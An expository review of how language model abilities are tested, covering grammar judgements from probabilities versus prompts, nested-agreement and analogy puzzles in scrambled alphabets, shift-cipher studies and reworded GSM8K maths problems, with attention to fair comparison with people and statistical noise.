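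Developmental psychologists expect extra task demands to hurt younger children most. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) looked for the same pattern in 13 open base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The grammar test used 650 sentence pairs from BLiMP and a second set built from the sentences in the dispute described below. Each question appeared twice, with the sentences once in each order, so a model that always answered "1" would score 50%.

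Measuring probability generally gave higher scores than asking, and the gap tended to be smaller in larger models. Two model families, Pythia and OLMo, did not score noticeably above 50% at any size when asked. A tester who only asked might have concluded that these models had learned no grammar.

The evidence that the gap shrinks with size is weaker for grammar than for word prediction. The statistical test gave p = 0.046 for grammar, barely under the usual limit of 0.05, and p = 0.005 for predicting the last word of a passage. Snapshots of one OLMo model during training also support the idea for word prediction. Performance rose quickly and levelled off when the researchers measured probabilities directly, but improved more slowly when they asked the model for the next word.

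### The dispute over eighty sentences

In 2023 the linguists Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct, and gave the same task to 80 people. The models tended to answer "yes" whatever the sentence, and their answers often changed when the researchers repeated a question. The human participants were more accurate and more consistent.

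*Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the materials by writing a partner for each sentence to make a minimal pair and comparing the probabilities of the two. The models now scored at or near 100% on every construction except centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another. People had also done badly on centre embedding, with 47.1% correct.

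They also questioned the original study's answer key, which marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical even though 43% of the participants accepted it. Some of the participants' "errors" may therefore be real differences in how they speak.

Finally, people had pressed one of two keys, while the models had answered in their own words. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues gave four models the same prompt that people had seen, which asked for C if the sentence was correct and N if it was not. The tendency to say yes disappeared in all but one model. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than people, but two older models, davinci-002 and davinci-003, stayed near chance even with the matching format. The evidence that these two can distinguish grammatical sentences therefore comes from the probabilities they assign.

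In *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024), the original team objected that people had judged sentences one at a time, whereas the new analysis let the models compare two. The team argued that if probability measures grammaticality, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they found classified 60% of the sentences correctly for davinci-002 and 58% for davinci-003, compared with 59% and 56% when the models were asked. They also pointed out that the sentences were online by the time Hu, Mahowald and colleagues tested GPT-4, so it may have done better because it had seen them in training.

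### Why a single cut-off fails

If the subject in the invented example were a rare noun with a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.05, and nothing else changed, the logarithm for that token would fall from −3.0 to −9.2, and the grammatical sentence's score would fall from −16.6 to −22.8. It would then score below the ungrammatical "Every child have studied", at −19.3, because the rare word lowers the score more than the grammatical error does. Longer sentences also score lower, since every extra token adds a negative number.

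Hu, Wilcox and colleagues built a theory around this problem. They assume that a writer first has a message m and then usually expresses it correctly, with a small probability ε of a slip. With some further assumptions, the log probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair are roughly:

log P(good) ≈ log P(m)

log P(bad) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + c

The constant c accounts for how many slips are possible and how common nearby messages are. Subtracting the second line from the first removes log P(m), so the difference depends on the error and not on the message. If the two sentences express different messages, the message terms do not cancel. For example, GPT-2 gives a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

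The theory predicts that models will do well when the two sentences in a pair are compared, and badly when a single cut-off is used to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested its predictions on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. In the English collections, the two models, GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 80% of pairs. When the researchers mixed all the sentences together, the chance that a random grammatical sentence scored above a random ungrammatical one was at most 0.75, where guessing would give 0.50.

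That figure already includes corrections for length and word frequency. One correction, SLOR, subtracts the log of each token's overall frequency from the token's log probability in the sentence, then averages the results. SLOR and a plain per-token average separated the sentences best, but neither separated them very well.

The critics' finding is therefore correct, but it does not show that the models lack grammar, because a model can be sensitive to agreement even if its probabilities depend mostly on other things. Success on pairs, however, does not show that a model can judge a single sentence as people do, so the critics were right to question the word "human-like" in the conclusion of Hu, Mahowald and colleagues. The sizes of the differences within pairs support that description better. The less surprising a sentence was relative to its partner, the more people accepted it, with correlations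 of −0.74 and −0.67 between surprise and acceptance for the two models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) similarly argues that the strength of a model's preference can reveal graded knowledge, even if a sentence is simply grammatical or not.

A model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to its output, may also signal grammaticality more clearly than its probabilities do. To test this, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish ordinary sentences from copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The probe used the hidden state at the end of each sentence. They then applied it to grammar tests it had not been trained on.

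The results for subject-verb agreement, across six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, were:

| Method | Right member of a pair chosen | Random good sentence scored above random bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, averaged over tokens | 79–88% | 0.60–0.64 |
| Probe of hidden states | 88–97% | 0.76–0.86 |

The probe came much closer to the human task of judging sentences one at a time. A general sense of whether a sentence is likely does not explain its success, because the probe did worse than probability on pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", where both sentences are grammatical but one is less plausible.

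### Nested sentences and the training people had

The second dispute concerns harder sentences, and here the researchers used probabilities from the start. In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (2022), Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues tested sentences with one agreement inside another. In "The keys that the man holds are", the inner verb "holds" agrees with "man", and the outer verb "are" agrees with "keys". They then inserted three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are".

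The researchers tested four sizes of GPT-2 and other kinds of models. On the inner verb of the short sentences, the GPT-2 models made almost no errors. With the three extra words, they fell below chance in one condition, when the middle noun was singular and the other two were plural, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds". Guessing would be right half the time, so a score below chance means something pulled the models towards the plural verb. In an earlier experiment, people had also found the inner verb harder than the outer one but had stayed above chance. The researchers concluded that the models' handling of syntax was brittle compared with people's.

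Millière and Rathkopf (2026) recount in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that Andrew Lampinen noticed the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback before the test, while the models had received only the unfinished sentences. When Lampinen gave models a prompt with a few worked examples, to match what the people had been given, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any that people had faced. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) also reports that a large model outperformed people on almost all of the nested structures.

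The examples may have taught the models the answer pattern, just as training may have taught it to the people, so this possibility does not favour either side. Size is a more serious complication. The GPT-2 models were small by later standards, so a larger model's success with examples does not show that GPT-2 had the ability in 2022. But that success does mean that Lakretz and colleagues could not attribute the whole gap between people and models to syntax.

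Both disputes are about what makes a test fair. For Leivada and colleagues, a fair comparison uses the same task and scoring for everyone. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues reply that a test should suit the group taking it, and that a squirrel's intelligence shouldn't be judged by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. Lampinen's change meets both standards, because it made the models' test conditions closer to those people had.

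Giving people and models the same test does not always make the comparison fair. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) gave both the same 42 comprehension questions in each language, three times each, in random order and with the same request for a one-word answer. It counted "unclear" and "impossible to answer" as wrong for both. This rule lowers a cautious test-taker's score more, and GPT-4 had lost marks by being cautious in the story about Jill's curtains.

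### Four ways to underestimate a model

Millière and Rathkopf think researchers readily infer a lack of competence from a model's failure but are reluctant to infer competence from its success. They describe four ways a tester may wrongly conclude that a model lacks an ability. In the first three, the tester overlooks some other cause of a failure.

The paper's main example of auxiliary demands is the question about which sentence is better. It also discusses the claim that some analogy puzzles require a model to count letters.

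A model can fail a test because it has too little computation for the main task, even when the tester has not added a second one. Many models do better if they can write out intermediate steps, just as a student may fail to solve a problem mentally but succeed with pen and paper. A low limit on reasoning effort can also cause a failure that a higher limit would remove.

Writing out steps is a skill, so Millière and Rathkopf ran an experiment that did not require it. They used a model by Jonas Geiping and colleagues that can repeat part of its internal computation before it produces a word, as many times as the tester chooses. The model had to complete a sentence about someone who was making lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars and "had to get larger jars because the ... were too big". With few repetitions, the model gave "jars" a higher probability than "glow sticks". With more repetitions,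 "glow sticks" became the more probable answer.

A single sentence with two possible answers is only an illustration, since a model whose preference changes will sometimes switch to the right answer by luck. Geiping and colleagues provide broader evidence. They found that scores on reasoning benchmarks rose with the number of repetitions.

**Interference between mechanisms.** A model may learn a method that works while another process inside it interferes. Researchers found this in small models trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. The models first memorised the training examples and later developed a general method, but the memorised answers interfered on new problems until further training removed them. Millière and Rathkopf argue that this shows more than a fragile ability, because researchers can isolate the general mechanism from the memorised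 answers, so it exists even while its output is suppressed. The argument is persuasive for small models whose workings researchers have mapped, but a tester who blames interference for a large model's failure would first have to find both mechanisms.

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing methods because people do not use them. A model that adds numbers correctly with a general method can add, even if people learn a different method. Millière and Rathkopf see the same mistake in arguments that models have no real knowledge of syntax, whatever structure they represent internally, because they learned by predicting words. A critic may answer that people must be the standard because human language is the only clear example of the ability. They accept people as a starting point for investigation, but not as a set of conditions that every competent system must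 meet. A difference in method can still be good evidence against competence if it predicts failures, because competence depends on whether the method works on new cases.

### When testers cannot use probabilities

Many commercial models do not provide the probabilities that this approach needs. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI stopped providing the log probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted their paper. OpenAI's chat models provided no token probabilities at the time, so Hu, Mahowald and colleagues could test GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 only by asking.

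Answers to grammar questions remain unstable in much newer models. *M-GATE* (2026) tested models on deliberately difficult sentences in many languages, with 100 items per language. Essentially all models scored at or below chance on the sets in Khmer, Japanese, Polish, Tagalog and Fijian. A model's best and worst scores over three runs in the same language differed by a median of 22 percentage points, about twice what sampling noise would produce. A tester cannot tell from such answers alone whether a model lacks the grammar or has it but cannot report it.

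Even when probabilities are available, later training may have changed them. For this reason, Wang and colleagues left out models trained to follow instructions. Hu and Frank also used only base models, as did Hu, Wilcox and colleagues. Their results provide little evidence about the assistants that most people use. However, probabilities can remain informative after further training. The Flan-T5 models and davinci-003 had all received such training, and in Hu and Levy's grammar tests their probabilities still generally did at least as well as their answers. All of these models are now old.

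### When to stop looking for a hidden ability

The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the whole search, arguing that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence and that extra time and resources cannot help it as they help a person who has misread a sentence. The second claim no longer holds in general. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments in which the same model solved more difficult maths and science problems when it was allowed more reasoning tokens.

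But one advantage of Katzir's position is that a failed test can count as evidence that a model lacks an ability. A model's defender can always suggest another way the test might have hidden the ability, and if every failure leads to an easier test, no result could show that the ability is missing. Lakretz and colleagues had already measured probabilities, which is supposed to keep a test from hiding an ability, but Lampinen still found something to change.

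A tester can avoid this by naming the suspected obstacle in advance and predicting what will happen without it. Hu and Frank did this when they predicted that the gap between the two methods would shrink as models grew, a prediction that could have failed. They admit that their notion of a task demand is informal, which weakens their evidence. They called a method undemanding if it resembled the model's training or narrowed the choice of answers, but another researcher could classify the same test differently after seeing the result.

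The easier test also needs a control that a system without the ability would fail. Minimal pairs provide this in part, because matching the words and the message removes many other reasons to prefer one sentence. The plausibility pairs do the same for Wang and colleagues' probe. If a model still fails after the tester has removed the named obstacle and the controls have worked, the tester should count the failure until someone proposes and tests another specific cause.

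Looking inside a model can help researchers decide whether a mechanism is missing or suppressed, but it can also lead them to credit the model with too much. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can sometimes decode information that contributes little to what a network does. The probe shows that hidden states contain information about grammaticality. To show that the model uses this information, researchers would have to alter it and check whether the model's choice between "has" and "have" changes.

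## Ciphers and letter puzzles in unfamiliar versions

In 2023 GPT-4 decoded 76% of a set of sentences coded by moving every letter forward three places in the alphabet, but only 2% of the same sentences coded with a shift of two. A person who can decode the first set can presumably also decode the second, because the procedure is the same and the smaller shift takes less counting.

In the grammar tests, researchers compared two ways of asking about the same sentences. They can also keep the question the same and change a detail that should not matter, such as the size of the shift in a cipher or the order of the alphabet. This tests the assumption that logically equivalent versions of a task are equally hard.

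### Predictions from the training objective

The cipher result comes from *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023). McCoy and colleagues started from what a model's training rewards, rather than from human abilities, and worked out which tasks should be hard for such a system. Biologists reason about animals this way. For example, Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds and returns for them months later, so it should have a good memory for places. In experiments, it does better on tests of this memory than the scrub jay, which relies much less on buried seeds.

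The "autoregression" of the title is next-word prediction, which takes up most of a language model's training. McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would leave three influences on accuracy, even in tasks with only one right answer:

1. Models should do better on tasks that are common in internet text, because they have had more practice.
2. They should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text.
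3. They should sometimes do better when the input is a probable piece of text, but this effect should be weaker.

The second prediction follows from Bayes' rule. For a given input, the most probable output is the one with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor is how well a candidate answer fits the input, and the second is how common the candidate is as text. Only one answer fits a coded message, so the second factor should make no difference. But a model that has learned the code imperfectly will give some weight to near misses, which may be much more common than the right answer.

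One test sentence was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". To illustrate with invented numbers, the coded word might fit "owl" with a probability of 0.9 and "own" with a probability of 0.05. After "building a bridge of their", the probability of "owl" might be 0.0005 and that of "own" 0.5. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.00045 for "owl" and 0.025 for "own", which makes the wrong word more than fifty times as likely. McCoy and colleagues expect a model's errors to look as if it carried out this calculation, but they do not claim that it does.

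### Common and rare ciphers

In a shift cipher, the writer moves each letter forward by a fixed number of places, starting again at "a" after "z". This is how "stay here" looks with two different shifts:

| Message | s | t | a | y | h | e | r | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted by 13 | f | g | n | l | u | r | e | r |
| Shifted by 2 | u | v | c | a | j | g | t | g |

To decode a shift cipher, the reader moves each letter back by the same number of places in the alphabet. Internet forum members use a shift of 13 to hide puzzle hints from people who don't want them, and it was about 60 times as common as a shift of 2 in a large collection of web text. Shifts of 1 and 3 are also fairly common. A shift of 1 is the simplest to explain, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3.

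McCoy and colleagues coded 100 sentences from a news site with every shift from 1 to 25. The prompt always named the shift and included an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about 50% with a shift of 13. With each of the other 22 shifts, it decoded less than 3%. The first prediction therefore holds, except that GPT-4 should have done best with a shift of 13, which was by far the most common in the web text. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training data contained a different mix of documents from that text.

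A sceptic might object that models read tokens, and so have no fair access to letters. But GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words correctly. The same pattern also appeared in other tasks, including arithmetic, which requires no spelling:

| Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
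| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort numbers in descending order | 80% | Sort numbers in ascending order | 82% |

The formula with 9/5 and 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The last row is a control. Ascending and descending order for numbers are mentioned about equally often in web text, and GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both orders. Sorting backwards is therefore not hard in itself, which makes it more likely that GPT-4 did poorly on reverse alphabetical order because that order is rare in web text.

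To test the second prediction, the researchers made the answers less probable, first by replacing some words with unlikely ones and then by shuffling the result. GPT-4's accuracy with a shift of 13 fell from 51% on the original sentences to 13% on the shuffled ones. The evidence for the third prediction was weaker, as expected. When GPT-4 encoded sentences, it got 21% of ordinary sentences and 11% of shuffled ones right, but in three other tasks the probability of the input made no significant difference. The effect was large for birthdays, which a model can only recall. GPT-4 gave the right date for 99% of the most frequently mentioned public figures and 23% of the least frequently mentioned.

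In a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, encoding and decoding are the same operation, because the alphabet has 26 letters and shifting forward or back gives the same result. Yet GPT-4 scored 51% when the answer was English and 21% when it was code. The gap cannot come from decoding being an easier procedure than encoding.

McCoy and colleagues tested only models. They assumed that people who can decode one shift can decode another, which is plausible, though some people would surely also read "own" for "owl". They gave GPT-4 basic prompts and argued only that rare versions are harder for it than common ones, not that it could never solve them.

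### Ciphers and reasoning models

OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) reported in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that o1 did about as well on the rare versions of five tasks as on the common ones. But its scores were so high that a difference might not have shown, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When all the words began with "i", o1 sorted them better into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also decoded improbable sentences better when the letters were shifted by 13 places than when they were shifted by 12.

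The probability of the answer still mattered a great deal. On shift ciphers, o1 decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from both first letters (100%) and second letters (99.9%), but used far more tokens before answering when it worked from second letters. A tester who recorded only accuracy would have concluded that the two versions were equally hard.

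*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, by Musawi and Lu (2025), tested GPT-4o on real words and on invented ones such as "rakibo", with 25 texts of each kind. GPT-4o usually wrote out every letter before giving its decoded answer.

| Shift | Real words decoded | Invented words decoded |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 28% |
| 6 | 80% | 40% |
| 9 | 68% | 32% |

The common shift had no advantage with invented words. Musawi and Lu suspect that GPT-4o had memorised the encoded forms of many real words for a shift of 3. The lower scores for invented words also fit the second prediction of McCoy and colleagues, since an invented word is an improbable answer.

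In another condition, GPT-4o had to write a table of the letter substitutions before its answer. Every table was correct, but with a shift of 9 the model coded or decoded only 2% of the texts correctly. It could list the substitutions but not reliably apply them across a whole text. Musawi and Lu also tried the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on a single pair of invented words. It decoded them correctly, though its written reasoning repeatedly expressed doubt about the result because it made no sense in English. It failed all five attempts to code them, swapping two neighbouring letters in four attempts and getting one letter wrong in the other. These tests date from the winter of 2024–25, and the strongest models have improved a great deal since.

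### An alphabet in a different order

A dispute about analogies involves the same question. If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what should "i j k l" change to? Most people answer "i j k m". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed such puzzles as a simplified setting for studying analogy because they require almost no knowledge.

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave letter puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 students. The puzzles used six kinds of change: extending a sequence, moving the last letter one step forward, moving the first letter one step back, removing a repeated letter, replacing a letter that doesn't belong, and sorting. Many added a complication, such as a reversed target or numbers in place of letters. GPT-3 scored above the students' average on most types of puzzle and also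 did well on three other kinds of analogy. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had acquired the ability to reason by analogy without training for these tasks.

The ordinary alphabet appears very often in training data, so GPT-3 might have relied on familiar runs of letters. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) describes a way to check with "counterfactual tasks", such as arithmetic in base 9 instead of base 10. A model with a general procedure should do about equally well on both versions of a task, while one whose procedure is tailored to the usual conditions should do worse on the altered version. GPT-4 and three other models mostly did worse on the altered versions but still better than chance, which suggests a mixture of general and tailored procedures.

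Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this idea to the letter puzzles. They made 28 alphabets by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and others out of symbols such as % and &. They gave 263 people 14 puzzles each and gave the same kinds of puzzle to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, always showing the alphabet. In an earlier critique, Damian Hodel and Jevin West had introduced another scrambled alphabet, "x y l k w b f z t n j r q ...".

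Suppose "b f z t" changes to "b f z n", and the task is to change "p d i c" in the same way. Only the last letter changes, from "t" to "n", which comes right after "t" in this alphabet. The letter right after "c" is "s", so the answer is "p d i s". A solver who reverted to the ordinary alphabet would write "p d i d".

On puzzles without added complications, people solved 75% on average across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well in every alphabet, while the models' scores dropped when letters were moved and dropped most with symbols. This difference shrank as the puzzles got harder. With one complication, people solved 36% and GPT-4 27%, and with three, both people and models did badly in every alphabet. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) used a smaller set of letter puzzles and also found that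 models did worse than people, including children, on altered versions.

Lewis and Mitchell also altered a puzzle in which the solver fills the empty cell in a grid of digits. The empty cell had always been at the bottom right. When they moved it, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected either score.

### The reply about counting

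*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) is a reply to Hodel and West and to an early version of Lewis and Mitchell's study. Webb, Holyoak and Lu argued that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to convert letters into positions, which requires precise counting, and that language models are known to count badly. On this view, counting is an auxiliary demand, so the models' failures reveal little about their ability to reason by analogy.

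To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. The puzzles used the scrambled alphabet above, with steps of one or two places. In a two-step puzzle, "q a h v" changes to "q a h m", because "m" comes two places after "v" in that alphabet, so "k w b f" should change to "k w b t". Ninety-nine people each solved six one-step puzzles, and 97 others each solved six two-step puzzles.

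Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people. With code, it solved 40 of 60 one-step puzzles and 30 of 60 two-step puzzles, roughly the human level. It used code on its own to look up positions, and it explained the rule accurately whenever its answer was right. Its score was nearly the same on a newly scrambled alphabet, so it had probably not memorised the puzzles. It failed nine of the ten two-step puzzles about extending a sequence. In those nine it used a step of one without measuring the step in code, while in the tenth it measured the step and answered correctly.

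In the full version of their study, Lewis and Mitchell answer that solving "p d i c" only requires understanding what "next" means in the alphabet provided, not knowing that "p" is the 21st letter. They had tested the models on this, and GPT-4 named the next letter or symbol correctly every time and the previous one at least 97% of the time. They also object that turning letters into numbers and subtracting them defeats the purpose of a puzzle designed to exclude arithmetic.

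### What could explain the drop

The models may have had no general ability to make analogies, they may have been unable to count positions, or the altered puzzles may have been harder for them only because those puzzles were rare.

To find out whether analogy or counting is at fault, a tester should supply the positions, for example by printing a number beside each letter, and change nothing else in the prompt. Neither team reports running this test. Webb and colleagues came close, but they also changed the instructions. They told GPT-4 to give only the answer when it had no code, and let it write out its reasoning when it did. The improvement may therefore have come from the reasoning, the code or both.

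Separating the effect of counting from that of rarity requires versions that are rare but need no extra counting. Lewis and Mitchell's symbol puzzles nearly meet this requirement. The simplest ones used alphabets of ten symbols and required only a step forward or back, which GPT-4 could do without error when asked just for the next or previous symbol. The models' scores still fell most on these puzzles, although there were only 40 of them. GPT-4's score also fell by 33 percentage points when the empty cell in the digit grid was moved, a change that adds no counting. The cipher results also suggest that rarity matters, since a shift of 2 needs less counting than a shift of 3. Together, these results suggest that Webb and colleagues' explanation is incomplete, although the nine failures on two-step sequences show that measuring distances was a real obstacle.

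The two explanations also overlap. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count the words in a list, its accuracy was more closely related to how common the right number was in web text (rank correlation 0.84) than to how large it was (0.70). Counting errors may therefore be partly due to rarity. But rarity needs a more precise definition, because replacing digits with symbols in the grid puzzles did almost no harm. Those puzzles only required the solver to see which symbols were the same. Unfamiliar characters seem to cause trouble mainly when a model has to follow an unfamiliar order.

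More time and better tools should help a model with a rare puzzle if rarity only makes the puzzle harder, but not if the model lacks the ability altogether. Webb and colleagues changed two things at once, but that does not matter for this question. GPT-4 used some combination of reasoning and code to find and apply the rule in an alphabet it had almost certainly never seen, so it had some ability to make analogies. Lewis and Mitchell's conclusion still holds in a narrower form, close to how they put it themselves. The ability was much less robust than in people, who needed no such help.

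Smaller models make similar errors even with the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested small open models on puzzles such as "b c d" changing to "a c d". After two examples, a Gemma model copied the unchanged last letter correctly every time but got the changed first letter right only 24% of the time. The first letter required a step backwards through the alphabet, which is rarer than a step forwards.

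### Current models on the scrambled alphabet

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five recent models 600 one-step and 600 two-step puzzles from the set Webb and colleagues used.

| Model | One-step puzzles | Two-step puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99% | 97% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81% | 76% |
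| Qwen3.8-27B | 64% | 63% |
| GLM-5.3 | 59% | 30% |

People in Webb and colleagues' study solved 51.5% of the two-step puzzles, significantly worse than they did on the one-step puzzles. Four of the five models now beat people on the two-step puzzles, and GPT-5.4 solved 89% of the one-step puzzles even at low reasoning effort. The strongest models can now cope with a scrambled alphabet, which earlier research found that people could do and models could not.

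The puzzles and their scrambled alphabet have been online since 2023, so some of these models may have been trained on them. Webb and colleagues had guarded against this by trying a second alphabet, but Long and colleagues used only the first. They also do not report whether the models could run code, so it is unclear how GPT-5.4 overcame the counting problem, if it had one.

Some of the low scores may result from scoring that accepts only one rule when others are valid. On two-step puzzles that require replacing a letter that doesn't belong, Kimi-K3 scored 48%, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen3.8-27B 3%. GPT-4 with code had failed all ten of its puzzles of this type, but Webb and colleagues judged that all ten answers followed a valid alternative rule. Sorting puzzles can also fit more than one rule. If "x k l y w" changes to "x y l k w", the rule may be to sort the letters or to swap the second and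 fourth. For "h r q a j", sorting gives "j r q a h" and swapping gives "h a q r j", but only the sorted answer counts as correct. According to Webb and colleagues, such alternatives accounted for 46% of the errors by GPT-4 with code and 39% of the human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. Long and colleagues required an exact match and did not separate out errors that followed an alternative rule.

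Their study also included no puzzles in the ordinary alphabet. GLM-5.3 may have scored 59% because the alphabet was scrambled or because it is poor at letter puzzles in general. Testing it on both alphabets would show which. GPT-5.4 already scores near the maximum, so a tester would learn little from its accuracy but could count its reasoning tokens, as McCoy and colleagues did with o1. If it uses many more tokens on the scrambled alphabet, that version is still harder for it.

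## Maths problems and prompts with changed wording

When a language model solves a problem about how many kiwis Oliver picked, it is worth checking whether it can also solve the same problem about Maya's plums. A teacher would not usually check this with a pupil, because the names make no difference to the sum. But the original problem may have been in the model's training data, or the model's answer may depend on details that a pupil would overlook. For example, a stray double space changed GPT-3.5's answer to a false-belief story. Unlike the scrambled alphabets, a reworded problem requires no unfamiliar procedure.

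### Four kinds of change

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tested 25 language models on changed versions of school maths problems. In the plain version of one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. Testers can change such a problem in four ways, and reports that models are brittle often don't distinguish between them.

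| Change | Example | Is the problem still as hard? |
|---|---|---|
| New names | Maya picks 44 plums | Yes |
| New numbers | Oliver picks 467 kiwis, then 589 | Not always, since larger numbers make the arithmetic harder |
| An irrelevant sentence | Five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average | No, since the solver must also decide whether the sentence matters |
| A new layout | "QUESTION -" instead of "Q:" | Yes for a person, if the scorer can still recognise the answer |

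*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) notes that changing the numbers in a problem is a good test for memorisation but also changes the mathematics. A model that fails only when the numbers change may have memorised the old answer, or it may be bad at adding. Changing the names avoids this ambiguity. Adding an irrelevant sentence has a different problem, which is that the tester could be wrong about its being irrelevant.

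### A hundred problems in fifty versions

The problems in GSM-Symbolic come from GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They can be solved using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The collection is so popular that some of its test questions may well have ended up in models' training data.

Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of the test questions into templates. In one question, someone has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, 62 toys in all, and the task is to find the number of balls, which is 14. The template replaces the names and numbers with variables. Each variable has a range of possible values, and the values must meet conditions such as giving a whole-number answer. A program then draws values at random and calculates the answer.

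The researchers generated 50 questions from each template and arranged them into 50 exams of 100 questions, so that each exam was a changed version of the same original. They read ten versions of every template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. Every prompt contained eight worked examples before the question and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

When only the names changed, scores stayed close to those on the original questions. They fell more when the numbers changed, and most when both changed. The table gives the average accuracy of six models.

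| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42% | 30.5% | 10.1% |

Adding irrelevant sentences lowered the models' scores by far the most. When the kiwi problem included the detail that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average, OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues then replaced the eight worked examples with eight solved versions of the same problem, without the added sentence. This raised the scores of a few weaker models considerably but barely changed the others. The researchers concluded that the models were copying steps from their training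 data rather than reasoning logically.

### Which drops are more than noise

A score on 100 questions is only an estimate of a model's accuracy, because another 100 questions of the same kind would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures how far such scores typically stray:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a model's score is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the model's accuracy and n is the number of questions. For a model with 90% accuracy and 100 questions, this is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 points. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the model's accuracy, so this model could score 85% on one exam and 94% on the next without any change in its ability.

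Desi Ivanova and colleagues applied this reasoning to GSM-Symbolic in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts). Phi-3-mini's drop from 85% to 80.7%, for example, is little more than one standard error. Of the 25 models, only Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 did significantly worse on the new versions, and Llama3-8b did significantly better, but all 25 did significantly worse with the irrelevant sentences.

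Two of the four significant changes are doubtful for another reason. In the published results, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7b have the same score on the new problems (25.6%) but different scores on the originals (50% and 33%). The two versions of Llama3-8b show the same pattern. One score in each pair may be a copying error, which would leave Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 as the only clear cases.

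Many small drops in the same direction can together be evidence of a real decline. The ICLR Blogposts analysis therefore took one model from each of seven groups of related models and tested them together. The decline was just significant for the largest models (p = 0.047) and not quite significant for the smallest (p = 0.078).

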